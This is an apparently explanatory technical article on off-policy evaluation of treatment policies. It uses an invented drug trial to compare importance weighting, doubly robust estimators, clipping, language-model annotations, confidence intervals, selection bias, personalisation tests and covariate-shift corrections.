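| 0%, 100% | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.0356 |

In the row with 50% for everyone, for instance, the model predicts 200 successes among the 400 younger patients on the drug and 25 among the 50 older ones. The actual counts are 320 and 15. The correction is (2 × 120 − 4 × 10) / 1,000 = 0.20, which raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.70.

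A good outcome model reduces the variance. An exact one removes the part due to the random treatment draw, which was more than half of the total, so n × Var(V̂) falls from 1.03 to 0.464. Importance weighting would need about 2,200 patients to be as precise as the doubly robust estimator with an exact model is with 1,000. A bad enough model is worse than no model, as the last row of the table shows. Even a perfect model leaves the variance from unpredictable individual outcomes, which the squared weights still multiply. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) makes this criticism more generally, arguing that the doubly robust approach gets its gains from the outcome model and does little about the variance that the weights introduce. However, according to Kato, Abe and colleagues (2020) in *A Practical Guide of Off-Policy Evaluation for Bandit Problems*, estimators of this type reach the lowest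 large-sample variance available to any well-behaved method, so 0.0215 is the lowest standard error such a method could reach in this trial.

The name "doubly robust" refers to the case in which the probabilities may be wrong as well. If the analyst uses μ̂ in place of μ, the bias is the average, under the target policy, of

(1 − μ/μ̂) × (m − E[Y | z, t]).

The two errors multiply, so the bias is zero if either error is zero. If the older patients' probability of getting the new drug were recorded as 0.5 instead of 0.25, importance weighting would give 0.67. The doubly robust estimate would be 0.72 with the 50% model and 0.70 with the exact model.

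### Keeping the model and the policy separate from the data

The cancellation works only if the model's prediction for a patient doesn't depend on that patient's own treatment and outcome. A flexible model fitted to the same records could reproduce every outcome exactly. The correction would then be zero, and the estimate would depend on the model's uncorrected predictions for treatments that patients didn't get. Dudík and colleagues therefore assume that the analyst fits the model on separate data, for instance one part of the trial. To use all the patients' data for evaluation, the analyst can instead use cross-fitting, which means fitting a model on each half, using it to evaluate the policy on the other half, and averaging the two estimates. In an adaptive trial, where records depend on one another, Kato and colleagues fit the model for each patient using only the patients who came earlier.

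The target policy has to be separate from the evaluation data for a similar reason. A policy learned from the trial tends to favour whatever happened to do well in it. If all four patients in a small group recovered on the new drug by luck, a learning algorithm may assign the drug to that group, and the same lucky outcomes will then inflate the policy's estimated value. Kato and colleagues point out that published studies often neglect this condition. They suggest learning the policy from an earlier period or a random part of the data and evaluating it on the rest.

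### How the estimators compare in tests

To measure an estimator's error, researchers need data in which they know the policy's true value. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li made such data from nine public classification data sets. In one of them, each record describes an image of a letter, and a policy names one of the 26 letters. They drew one letter at random for each record and kept only whether that letter was correct, as if a logging rule had tried one treatment. They computed the policy's true error rate from the full data. They repeated the draw 500 times for each data set.

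The bias of importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator never exceeded 0.007, while that of the direct method, with a linear model, ranged from 0.063 to 0.281. On the letter data set, the root mean squared error was 0.049 for importance weighting and 0.030 for the doubly robust estimator. On two sets of handwritten digits, the doubly robust estimator was no more accurate than importance weighting. On the two smallest data sets, with 214 and 336 examples, the direct method had a smaller error than importance weighting despite its bias (0.147 against 0.194, and 0.129 against 0.137). The doubly robust estimator was the most accurate on both, but only slightly better than the direct method on the smallest.

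They also estimated the average number of visits to a web portal, 23.8 per user, from samples in which some users were more likely to appear than others. The doubly robust estimator reduced the error of importance weighting by 13.6% on average. This gain came from an ordinary linear model with about 5,000 features, and it is much smaller than the one-third reduction from an exact model in the invented trial.

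### When few patients got the treatment

The trial's investigators gave older patients the new drug with probability 0.25. Lower probabilities would have exposed fewer older people to a drug that suits them badly, at a cost to the estimate:

| Older patients' probability of the new drug | Expected number on it | Weight | Effective sample size | Standard error, importance weighting | Standard error, doubly robust (exact model) |
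|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 | 4 | 417 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 20 | 179 | 0.045 | 0.034 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 100 | 46 | 0.082 | 0.067 |

When the probability is 0.01, about 400 patients still get the new drug, but they provide only as much information as 46 equally weighted patients. Even a perfect outcome model helps less as the probability falls, because most of the variance comes from the unpredictable outcomes of two patients.

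The warning signs can also disappear. If each of the 200 older patients has a 0.01 probability of getting the new drug, there is a 13% chance that none of them gets it. Every patient on the drug would then have a weight of 2, and the effective sample size would be 400, which looks excellent. Importance weighting would give about 0.64, because it counts the older patients as if they had all failed. The self-normalised estimate would be about 0.80, because it treats them as if they did as well as the younger ones. Scoring failures instead of successes would give an importance-weighted failure rate of 0.16, which implies 84% success. The average weight is a useful check, because it should be close to 1 and would be only 0.8 here.

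If the logging rule never gave older patients the new drug, a larger trial would not reduce these errors. The direct method and the doubly robust estimator would still produce an estimate, but it would depend on the model's prediction of how older patients respond to the drug, which no record could correct. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that has never prescribed a recently developed drug, where no method can reliably evaluate a policy of using it from the hospital's records. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that most proposed remedies for missing overlap still fail when the treatment is entirely new or the logging rule was not random at all.

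The logging rule therefore matters as much as the estimator. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) observes that most of the literature takes the data as given, although the logging probabilities strongly affect both bias and variance in finite samples. In adaptive trials, precise evaluation conflicts with patient benefit, because the algorithms that are best at steering patients away from worse treatments push those treatments' probabilities towards zero. Kato and colleagues warn that the variance then grows without limit.

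### Weight clipping

Clipping, or truncation, caps the weights so that a few patients cannot dominate the estimate. This reduces variance but introduces bias. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses a cap proportional to √n, where n is the sample size, citing a 2008 result by Ionides that this rate best balances bias and variance in large samples. Because the cap rises with n, the bias shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

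In the invented trial, the ceiling of √1,000 is about 32, so it doesn't change the weights of 2 and 4. A ceiling of 3 would lower the average estimate to 0.685 and the standard error only to 0.031, so the typical error would grow from 0.032 to 0.034. If older patients' probability of getting the new drug were 0.01, clipping their weights from 100 to 32 would lower the average estimate to 0.66, but the standard error would fall from 0.082 to 0.038. The typical error would be 0.056, about a third smaller than without clipping.

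The direction of the bias depends on how the analyst scores the outcome. Clipping shrinks the contribution of the rarely treated patients, here the older ones, so the drug looks worse than it is if 1 means success and better than it is if 1 means failure. In the second case, the clipped estimate of the failure rate is 0.20 instead of 0.30, because nearly half of the failures would be among the older patients, whose weights were cut. Clipping an estimate of deaths or side effects can therefore make a dangerous policy look safe.

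The doubly robust estimator reduces the bias from clipping because the outcome model compensates for the part of the weight that clipping removes. Dudík and colleagues treat clipping as a deliberate inflation of the logging probabilities, so the product formula for the bias applies. With the same ceiling and a model that predicts 50% for older patients, the bias is 0.03 upwards, and with an exact model it is zero.

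### Weighting by the outcome alone

When the target policy is far from the logging rule, the weights can vary widely even if the outcomes hardly change. In the extreme case where treatment makes no difference to the outcome, the plain average of all the records is already the right answer, and weighting only adds noise. *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023) builds an estimator on this observation. Its weight depends only on the outcome:

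V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ r(Yᵢ) Yᵢ, where r(y) = P(y under the target policy) / P(y under the logging rule).

This marginal ratio r(y) equals the average importance weight among patients with outcome y, so an analyst can estimate it by regressing the importance weights on the outcomes. All patients then contribute, including those on the standard drug, whose importance weight is 0. If r(y) is known exactly, the estimator never has a larger variance than importance weighting. The difference in variance grows as the importance weights vary more among patients with the same outcome, which tends to happen when there are many treatments or many context variables. The estimator may do better or worse than the doubly robust estimator.

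In the invented trial, 70% of patients would succeed under the target policy and 65% did under the logging rule, so r is 0.70/0.65 = 1.08 for a success and 0.30/0.35 = 0.86 for a failure. With these exact weights, the standard error would be 0.016. This is below the floor of 0.0215 only because the weights contain the 0.70 that the analyst is trying to find. If the analyst estimates r from the same 1,000 records, the average importance weight among the 650 successes is 700/650, and the estimate is 650/1,000 × 700/650 = 0.70. This is the importance-weighted estimate again, with the same standard error. Estimating r from a separate training set, which the method calls for, moves the noise into r but doesn't remove it. The method therefore helps little when the outcome is success or failure. With a continuous outcome, a smooth fitted curve for r can average out some of the noise, but a poor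 fit biases the estimate even when the logging probabilities are known.

In theory, with enough training data, this estimation error adds negligible bias and the variance falls below that of importance weighting. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) supports this with tests on synthetic data. Across three configurations, the marginal ratio estimator had lower error than importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator, with or without self-normalising. Self-normalising the marginal ratio estimator itself helped when some weights were very high, and otherwise made little difference or slightly increased the error.

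### Adding predicted outcomes to the data

If too few patients got a treatment, an analyst can ask someone to predict how other patients would have done on it. Tang and Wiens call these predictions counterfactual annotations and imagine clinicians supplying them. They first show that adding annotations to the data as extra records can give a wrong estimate even when every annotation is correct. In their example, half of patients have outcome 1 and half have outcome 0 on any treatment, so every policy has a value of 0.5. The data contain one patient of each kind, and an annotator correctly predicts that the patient with outcome 1 would have had the same outcome on the other treatment. Adding this prediction as a third record counts that patient twice, so the estimate for a new policy is 2/3.

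Their solution keeps each patient's total weight at 1, divides it between the real outcome and the annotations, and recalculates the importance weights to match. In the simplest case, every patient has an annotation for every treatment they didn't get, and each treatment gets equal weight. The estimate uses the real outcome when the target policy assigns the treatment the patient received, and the annotation otherwise. For the invented trial, it would use 450 real outcomes and 550 annotations.

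The method is unbiased if the annotations are right on average. If the annotators thought that 50% of older patients would recover on the new drug, instead of 30%, the estimate would be 0.73, because it would use the annotators' predictions for 150 of the 200 older patients. Adding more patients wouldn't reduce this error.

*CANDOR* compares three ways to put annotations into the doubly robust estimator: in the outcome model, in the weighted correction, or in both. Mandyam and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are known and overlap holds, annotations in the outcome model alone never cause bias, however wrong they are. Errors in annotations used in the correction carry over into the estimate, which can then be worse than if the annotations had been ignored. This is because the errors of a bad outcome model cancel only when the correction uses real outcomes. In the invented trial,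 an outcome model that is exact for younger patients but has learned the annotators' 50% for older ones still gives 0.70 on average, with the standard error rising from 0.0215 to 0.0221.

### Annotations from language models

*APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write the annotations because clinicians' time is expensive. It used records from MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at a Boston hospital, for two routine decisions, how much potassium and how much sodium to give by infusion. The model received a description of the patient, a passage from a clinical reference work and a dose that the patient hadn't received, and predicted the blood level of potassium or sodium three hours after the infusion. A fixed formula turned this level into an outcome between 0 and 1, with 1 for any level in the normal range. The paper tested five language models from 2024 and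 early 2025 on doses that patients did receive. They predicted whether the level would be low, normal or high with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium.

To test the policy estimates, the researchers divided the patients into two groups, learned a policy from each, and estimated the value of one group's policy from the other group's records. When they split by sex, the two policies were almost the same, the error was already near zero, and annotations helped little or not at all. When they split by dose and used the records of low-dose patients to estimate the value of a high-dose policy, annotations cut the root mean squared error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. The gains levelled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. By then, the doses in the combined data were spread almost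 evenly, and the researchers suggest using that evenness, measured as entropy, to decide when to stop collecting annotations. Averaging the predictions of two language models did no better than using the best one.

These results come from the direct method. The hospital's treatment probabilities were unknown, so the team did not use weights, and nothing in the estimate corrects a wrong annotation. The task was also favourable because the outcome depended on a single blood test that responds fairly predictably to the dose. The reference value was the average outcome of the patients who received the high doses, and they may have differed from the low-dose patients in other ways.

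### Synthetic patients

*PERRY* replaces individual annotations with a generative model, which produces whole synthetic treatment histories. It is designed for sequences of decisions. One of its two methods, DR-PPI, fits the generative model on half of the data and uses it to simulate patients under the target policy. For a single decision, the estimate is the average simulated outcome plus a correction, which is the average over the other half of

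wᵢ × Yᵢ − (average simulated outcome for a patient with context Zᵢ).

The halves then swap roles, and the two estimates are averaged. The correction removes the generative model's bias in large samples, but it applies the importance weight to the whole outcome rather than only to the model's error, so most of the variance of importance weighting remains. Even with a perfect generative model and a known patient mix, the standard error in the invented trial would fall only from 0.0321 to 0.0315.

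Mandyam and colleagues compared 95% confidence intervals, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, in three simulators and on potassium treatment in MIMIC-IV. In the sepsis simulator, DR-PPI's interval was 1.19 wide, while those from importance weighting were 1.48 to 1.58 wide. On MIMIC-IV, where the generative model was poor, both methods gave intervals 1.19 wide with the usual formula, too wide to be of much use when the true value was 0.746. Over repeated runs, DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time.

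Adding the synthetic records to the real ones without a correction was much worse. On MIMIC-IV, that gave an interval only 0.008 wide, and the true value lay outside it. The same happened with importance weighting in all four settings. There were so many simulated patients that chance error almost vanished, but the generative model's bias remained. On MIMIC-IV, the standard doubly robust estimator instead gave an interval more than 10²¹ wide because its learned outcome model was so inaccurate.

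*PERRY*'s other method, CP-Gen, estimates the value for patients who start in a given state. It takes the simulated average for that state and adds a margin based on how far real and simulated outcomes differed in past records. The resulting intervals averaged 0.21 in width on MIMIC-IV and contained the true value in 94% of runs, but in two of the simulators they contained it in 92%, slightly below the 95% target.

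Both methods depend on accurate treatment probabilities. In a simulator whose logging rule chose evenly among 11 actions, coverage began to fall once the assumed probabilities were off by 0.01, about a tenth of their true value, and it fell more for DR-PPI. When the importance-weighting and DR-PPI intervals are both valid, the researchers recommend using the narrower one. But choosing the narrower interval after seeing both can push coverage below 95%, and they leave a rigorous rule to future work.

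## Uncertainty and the decision that a policy has passed

In the invented trial, the doubly robust estimator with an exact outcome model gives the new drug an estimated value of 0.70, with a standard error of 0.0215. To decide whether the policy should go ahead, the hospital also has to know how its patients would do without it, how large an improvement would justify the change, and how far off the estimate could be by chance.

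### The pass rule

The comparator is the policy that patients would otherwise get, here the standard drug for everyone. The margin is the smallest gain over the comparator that would justify switching, given the new drug's price, its side effects and the work of changing practice. The hospital should set the margin before anyone sees the results. The policy passes if the lower end of a confidence interval for the gain is above the margin.

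The usual interval relies on the fact that an average of many independent contributions roughly follows a normal distribution. It runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above, and misses the true gain in about 5% of repeated trials, half of them on each side. For the gain of the new drug over the standard one, the smallest variance that a well-behaved method can reach in large samples is

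n × Var = Var[g(Z)] + E[s²(new) / μ(new | Z) + s²(standard) / μ(standard | Z)],

where g(z) is the gain among patients with context z and s² is the variance of the outcome on each drug in that context. In the trial this is 0.026 + 0.875 = 0.90, so the standard error is √(0.90 / 1,000) = 0.030. The estimated gain is 0.12 and the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.18.

The policy passes with a margin of zero or 0.05. It fails with a margin of 0.10, even though the estimate is above 0.10, because there are too few data to show the required gain. The policy may still be good enough. If the investigators repeated the trial many times, the policy would pass in about 98% of trials with a margin of zero and in about 65% with a margin of 0.05.

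Whether the policy passes also depends on the comparator. Its gain over the trial's own mixture of the two drugs, which has a value of 0.65, is only 0.05, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.08. The policy therefore passes if the required margin is zero but fails if it is 0.05.

Estimating the difference between two policies directly makes better use of the same patients than computing a separate interval for each policy and checking whether they overlap. In the example, the interval for the gain starts at 0.06. The separate intervals are 0.04 apart, with the new drug's lower end at 0.66 and the standard drug's upper end at 0.62.

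This pass applies only to the trial's own patient mix. The interval accounts for chance in which patients enrolled, which drug they were assigned and their outcomes, but not for a hospital whose patients are older. Even within the trial, the gain among older patients is −0.20, with an interval from −0.35 to −0.05. A hospital could also require that the data not show a loss in any large group, and the policy would then fail.

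### Intervals without the normal approximation

The normal interval is only approximate, and the approximation is worst when a few patients have large weights. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that is valid at any sample size, provided that the patients are independent and their contributions are bounded. Its half-width, as *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives it, is

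b × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted chance of error and b is the distance between the smallest and largest possible contributions of one patient. For plain importance weighting, *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) sets b to the largest outcome divided by the smallest logging probability, which is 1/0.25 = 4 in the trial. The doubly robust contributions to the gain run from −1.4 to 2.6, so b is 4 for them as well.

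Hoeffding's inequality ignores how much the contributions actually vary. The empirical Bernstein bound, which *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) applies to policy values, uses the sample variance V:

√(2Vx / n) + 7bx / (3(n − 1)).

Here x is ln(2/δ) for an error of δ at one end of the interval, or 4.38 for an error of 2.5%. The range b now appears only in the second term, which shrinks quickly as n grows.

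| Method | Half-width | Interval for the gain | Patients needed to exclude zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.059 | 0.06 to 0.18 | 240 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.130 | −0.01 to 0.25 | 1,130 |
| Hoeffding | 0.172 | −0.05 to 0.29 | 2,050 |

With the same 1,000 patients, the policy therefore passes under one method and fails under the other two. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* describes strict intervals as usually too pessimistic, and reports that analysts use the normal approximation instead. But Bottou and colleagues find the Bernstein interval reasonably competitive, with a much stronger guarantee. The normal interval is easier to defend with 1,000 patients, including about 50 older people on the new drug, than with 240, which would include only about 12.

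When a treatment is very rare, an interval based on the range of the weighted outcomes is too wide to be useful. In a hypothetical trial described by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, most patients on the novel treatment have a weight of 5, but those in the high-risk group have a weight of 1,000. With 1,000 patients, Hoeffding's interval would extend 43 either side of the estimate, even though the outcome cannot exceed 1. The intervals that Waudby-Smith and colleagues propose don't require the analyst to know the largest weight. In their simulations, the fixed-sample versions were also much narrower than those from a well-known 2015 finite-sample method.

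### Checking the data while they accumulate

An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose the interval for the gain includes zero, so the investigators recruit more patients and recompute it. The final sample size now depends on the results, and each look is another chance for the interval to exclude zero by luck. If a policy has no gain and the investigators look five times, at equally spaced sample sizes, the 95% interval will exclude zero at least once in about 14% of trials.

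A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Investigators can therefore check the results after each patient and stop at any time. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) applies this method to "gated deployment", in which investigators collect data under the current policy and switch to the new one only when its interval shows that it is better.

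One construction, which Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend, works like a series of bets. For a candidate value c, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the weighted outcomes will average more than c. Each patient multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λᵢ × (wᵢYᵢ − c),

where the analyst chooses the stake λᵢ before seeing that patient's result and keeps it below 1/c, so that the money never runs out. If the policy's true value is c, the bets are fair, and a gambler in a fair game has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding 20 units. The analyst can therefore rule out c as soon as the gambler has 20 units. The lower bound is the smallest value that the analyst has not ruled out.

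With c = 0.5 and a constant stake of 0.2, a success on the new drug in the invented trial multiplies the money by 1.3 for a younger patient and by 1.7 for an older one. Every other record multiplies it by 0.9. The true value is 0.70, so the money grows by about 2% per patient and typically passes 20 units after roughly 140 patients.

The same method can bound a gain directly. Each patient contributes w₁Y − [1 − w₂(1 − Y)], where w₁ is the weight for the new policy and w₂ the weight for the comparator. The average of this quantity is the gain. The quantity is never below −1, however large the weights are, and the betting argument requires only that lower bound.

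Intervals that allow the results to be checked at any time are wider. In large samples, one common type of confidence sequence, tuned to be narrowest at 1,000 patients, extends about 3.0 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96. In the example, the interval for the gain would run from 0.03 to 0.21, so the policy would still pass with a margin of zero.

The betting interval also assumes that the policy's value stays constant during the trial. In a simulation where the value changed abruptly after 1,000 observations, the interval failed to cover the average value. Waudby-Smith and colleagues provide wider intervals for that case, which track the average value so far.

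### When earlier outcomes set the probabilities

In a response-adaptive trial, the weighted estimate is still right on average, but a confidence interval based on the normal approximation can fail. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (Zhan, Hadad and colleagues, 2021) explains why.

In one simulation, an algorithm assigns five treatments to 1,000 people. One treatment is best for 60% of people, and each of the others is best for 10%. The target policy gives everyone the first treatment. As the algorithm learns, it gives that treatment to fewer of the other 40%, so those who still get it have ever larger weights. Over 1,000 repeats, the doubly robust estimates had a high variance and many extreme values. The direct method's estimates were biased downwards. When a treatment's early results are poor by chance, the algorithm gives it less often, so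 later data correct the low average less than they would correct a high one.

The problem is worst when treatments are equally good. Suppose two drugs both work half the time, and early luck leads the algorithm to give the new drug with probability 0.9 in some trials and 0.1 in others. With an exact outcome model, each later patient adds a variance of 0.25/0.9 = 0.28 to the estimate of the new drug's value in the first case and 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 in the second. The standard error then depends on the same early luck that affects the estimate. The error divided by the standard error no longer follows a normal curve, so the multiplier of 1.96 is wrong.

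Zhan and colleagues repair this by giving less influence to patients who arrived when the probabilities were unfavourable. For each point in the trial, they calculate

v = average over contexts of Σₜ π(t | z)² / μ(t | z),

which is roughly proportional to the variance of a new patient's doubly robust contribution. They then take a weighted average of the contributions. Their MinVar scheme gives each patient an influence of 1/v, which comes close to minimising the variance. Their StableVar scheme uses 1/√v, so that every patient adds about the same amount of variance whatever the algorithm was doing at the time. This equal spread is what brings back the normal curve.

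Suppose the invented trial cut older patients' chance of getting the new drug from 0.25 to 0.01 halfway through. For the policy of giving everyone the new drug, v would rise ninefold, from 2.4 to 21.6.

| Average | Influence of first-half to second-half patients | Standard error of the policy's value |
|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | 1 : 1 | 0.050 |
| StableVar | 3 : 1 | 0.033 |
| MinVar | 9 : 1 | 0.029 |

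Both schemes also give less weight to the younger patients in the second half, although nothing changed for them. Zhan and colleagues therefore offer a version that sets the weights separately for each context. With MinVar, this version would lower the standard error to about 0.025.

The proof that StableVar gives a valid normal interval requires that the probabilities not shrink too fast and that they settle down in much the same way in every repeat of the trial. A greedy algorithm choosing between equally good treatments can violate the second condition. The version with separate contexts needs a stricter form of that condition.

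In simulations with four treatments, two versions of the adaptive method were tested, one that used context and one that ignored it. When the best treatment differed between groups of people, both had correct 95% coverage and narrower intervals than the ordinary doubly robust estimator. When all treatments were the same, only the version that ignored context had correct coverage. On 86 public data sets, the adaptive schemes reduced the typical error on most, often by half. A trial may well compare drugs that turn out to be equal, so the version that ignores context is the safer default for a pass rule, with StableVar as the weighting scheme because it is the one with the proof.

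The confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and colleagues are an alternative that allows the treatment probabilities to depend on past data in any way. They don't require these probabilities to stabilize during the trial, but they give wider intervals. Neither approach helps if the algorithm picks treatments without any randomness.

### The best of many candidates

All of these intervals assume that the analyst chose the policy before seeing the data. Suppose a team has 20 equally good candidate policies and estimates each one independently with a standard error of 0.032. Some estimates will be too high by luck, and the team will pick the highest. A formula from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, gives the expected largest of n standard normal draws as about (0.2069 × ln(ln n)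 + 0.942)⁴. For n = 20 this is 1.87, so on average the winner looks 1.87 × 0.032 = 0.06 better than it is, which is half of the gain in the worked example.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option chosen for its high estimated value tends to do worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. If none of the 20 policies is better than the comparator, the chance that at least one passes, with a lower bound above zero, is about 40%, compared with 2.5% for a single policy.

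Twenty equally good policies with independent estimates are close to a worst case. Policies evaluated on the same patients usually share much of their error, and with a correlation of 0.75 the winning score's excess over the best candidate's true value would be 0.03. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that the average excess is largest when all candidates are equally good, and that the excess per observation shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

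Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound, instead of the highest estimate, doesn't remove the bias. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* proves this for single treatments in its supplement and predicts the same for policies.

The remedy, as for a learned policy, is to make the choice on one part of the data and compute the interval once on the rest. If the team in the example used half of its patients to make the choice, the standard error of the gain would rise from 0.030 to 0.042 and the interval would run from 0.04 to 0.20. The policy would still pass with a margin of zero, but not with a margin of 0.05.

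With only 20 candidates, the team could instead use all the data and demand stronger evidence from each candidate by splitting the 2.5% error among them. The lower bound would then be 0.03, which is 3.02 standard errors below the estimate. This is not practical for a learning algorithm that searches an enormous set of policies, because the intervals would be too wide to be useful. Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) follow the held-out approach for bandit algorithms at a Brazilian bank in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*. They treat the results as a way to screen candidates and do not expect them to guarantee the exact ranking in live use.

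### Testing whether personalising helps at all

Many target policies are personalised, so a natural comparator is the single treatment that does best on average. The analyst must learn both the personalised policy and the best single treatment from the data, and evaluating them on the same data brings back the selection bias. Zhaoqi Li and Emma Brunskill designed the K-fold Personalization Test for this problem.

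The test randomly splits the data into K parts, six in the main experiments. With six, it uses three parts to learn the personalised policy and the best single treatment, two to fit the outcome and probability models, and one to estimate the difference between the two policies with a doubly robust formula. The parts rotate through these roles, as in cross-fitting. The test repeats this with new random splits and averages the results, and its variance estimate includes the variation between splits.

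Differences in benefit alone don't justify personalising treatment. If the new drug in the invented trial worked for 55% of older patients instead of 30%, it would help younger patients much more than older ones but would still be the best choice for everyone. With the actual 30%, keeping older patients on the standard drug raises the value from 0.70 to 0.74. If the investigators had specified that rule beforehand, the interval for the 0.04 gain would run from 0.01 to 0.07.

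Li and Brunskill applied the test to four data sets:

| Data | People | Result for personalising |
|---|---|---|
| Job Corps, a US training programme, with altered wages for ages 18 to 19 | 10,214 | Gain of $10.10 a week (z = 3.65) |
| Drug, psychotherapy or both for chronic depression | 647 in earlier analyses | No significant gain |
| Prompts to help people finish online courses | 199,517 | 0.18 ± 0.26 percentage points, not significant |
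| Recommending one of 10 jokes | 48,447 | Gain of 0.134 points out of 5 (z = 6.51) |

The Job Corps result is a check that the method can find a benefit, because the researchers had added one to the data. They raised the wages of 18- and 19-year-olds in the control group by $30 a week and lowered those of trainees of the same age by $5.

Some simpler methods split the data only once, so whether an analyst finds a benefit can depend on the split. When these methods were run on 100 random splits of the depression data, two of them found a significant benefit in 7% and 8% of splits. On 100 random splits of the Job Corps data, splitting the data in half missed the built-in benefit in 11%. These percentages measure how unstable the methods are on one data set, not their false-positive rate over repeated trials. Li argues in Stanford's *Statistical test helps judge the value of personalization*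 (2026) that a false positive in the depression case could lead health workers to spend a lot of effort on tailoring that does nothing.

The test's guarantee against false positives holds in large samples and requires one treatment to be the best on average. It therefore doesn't yet cover a treatment that helps women as much as it harms men, a case where personalising would matter most. A negative result applies only to the kind of policy the analyst allowed the test to learn. The researchers' group, Stanford AI for Human Impact, has released the test as free software called *kpe* for Python and R.

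### Narrow intervals around wrong estimates

A lower bound can mislead when the estimate at the centre of the interval is wrong. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, call one version of this problem the interval trap. They tested it on a public set of forest records for which they knew the policy's true value, 0.729. The direct method gave an interval from 0.679 to 0.688, about one-sixth as wide as those from importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator, but only the wider intervals contained the true value. Real click records from a fashion website gave the same pattern. A pass rule that accepted any interval, however the analyst computed it, would favour methods whose intervals understate their error.

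Their protocol asks five things of a policy before anyone trusts its estimated gain:

- whether the outcome used for learning points the same way as the outcome that matters
- whether a personalised policy is needed at all
- whether there is enough signal to learn from
- whether the intervals are right and enough records match the target policy
- how long the final outcome takes to arrive

The first check matters when the real outcome is slow and the algorithm learns from a quicker substitute. In one simulation, the substitute correlated well with the real outcome across people (0.77) but ranked the treatments in exactly the reverse order. A policy that maximised the substitute chose the worst treatment and did 50% worse than random choice. Similarly, a drug might improve a laboratory value but leave patients no healthier. To detect this, the analyst has to compare the average substitute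 outcome with the average real outcome for each treatment, as well as comparing the two outcomes for each person.

The second check guards against a misleading comparator. In a simulation where personalising had no benefit, the personalised policy beat random choice by 11.6%. All of that gain came from avoiding poor treatments, which giving every patient the same well-chosen treatment could also have done. The analyst could not always identify that treatment, because in 31% of runs the best treatment in the training data was not the best in the evaluation data.

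The protocol's only deployment was at an online marketplace, not in a clinic, and involved about five versions of a push notification. A same-day signal substituted for the real outcome, conversion within 30 days. Ranking the messages by this signal nearly reversed their order by conversions (correlation about −0.8), although five messages are too few to be sure. The team then ran a live test with a different signal, which made no difference to the main business result. They attribute this to the messages being almost equally effective for most customers. The evidence for the protocol therefore comes mainly from simulations and public data. Lee, Dash and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, and in their protocol a pass only clears a policy for a live test.

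## Correcting the estimate for a known change in patients

The trial's 0.70 applies to a population in which 20% of patients are older. Suppose 60% of the second hospital's patients are older, according to its records, and each drug works as well at a given age there as it did in the trial. This is a covariate shift, meaning that the patient mix changes but the outcomes for a given context and treatment stay the same. The hospital can correct the estimate as long as the trial included every kind of patient the hospital treats.

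### The error from ignoring the change

Let Q(z) be the share of the new population with context z. The policy value there uses Q in place of P:

V_Q(π) = Σ_z Q(z) × v(z).

For the new drug this is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.50, and for the standard drug it is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.54.

The density ratio d(z) = Q(z) / P(z) is how common a context is in the new population compared with the old one. It is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for younger patients and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for older ones. Because Q(z) = P(z) × d(z), the new value is the average of d(Z) × v(Z) over the old population. The ratio itself has an average of 1 there, so

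V_Q − V_P = E_P[d(Z) v(Z)] − E_P[d(Z)] × E_P[v(Z)] = Cov_P(d(Z), v(Z)).

The change in value is therefore the covariance, in the old population, between the density ratio and the conditional value. In the example it is 0.8 × (0.5 − 1) × (0.80 − 0.70) + 0.2 × (3 − 1) × (0.30 − 0.70) = −0.20. An analyst who ignores the change in patients overestimates the new drug's value by 0.20, about six times the standard error of 0.032, and adding more trial patients would not reduce this error.

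A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the error disappears if any of the three is zero. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) gives the same condition for treatment effects. A trial's estimate of the average effect is wrong only if the chance of enrolling and the effect both vary between patients and are correlated with each other. For example, a trial that recruits too few women still gives the right average if women respond as men do.

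### When the ranking of two policies changes

The same formula applies to the gain of one policy over another. If g(z) is the gain among patients with context z, a new patient mix changes the average gain by Cov_P(d(Z), g(Z)). The new drug's gain over the standard one is 0.20 for younger patients and −0.20 for older ones, so the covariance is −0.16 and the average gain falls from 0.12 to −0.04. If a is the share of older patients, the average gain is 0.20 × (1 − 2a), so the standard drug is better on average when more than half of the patients are older.

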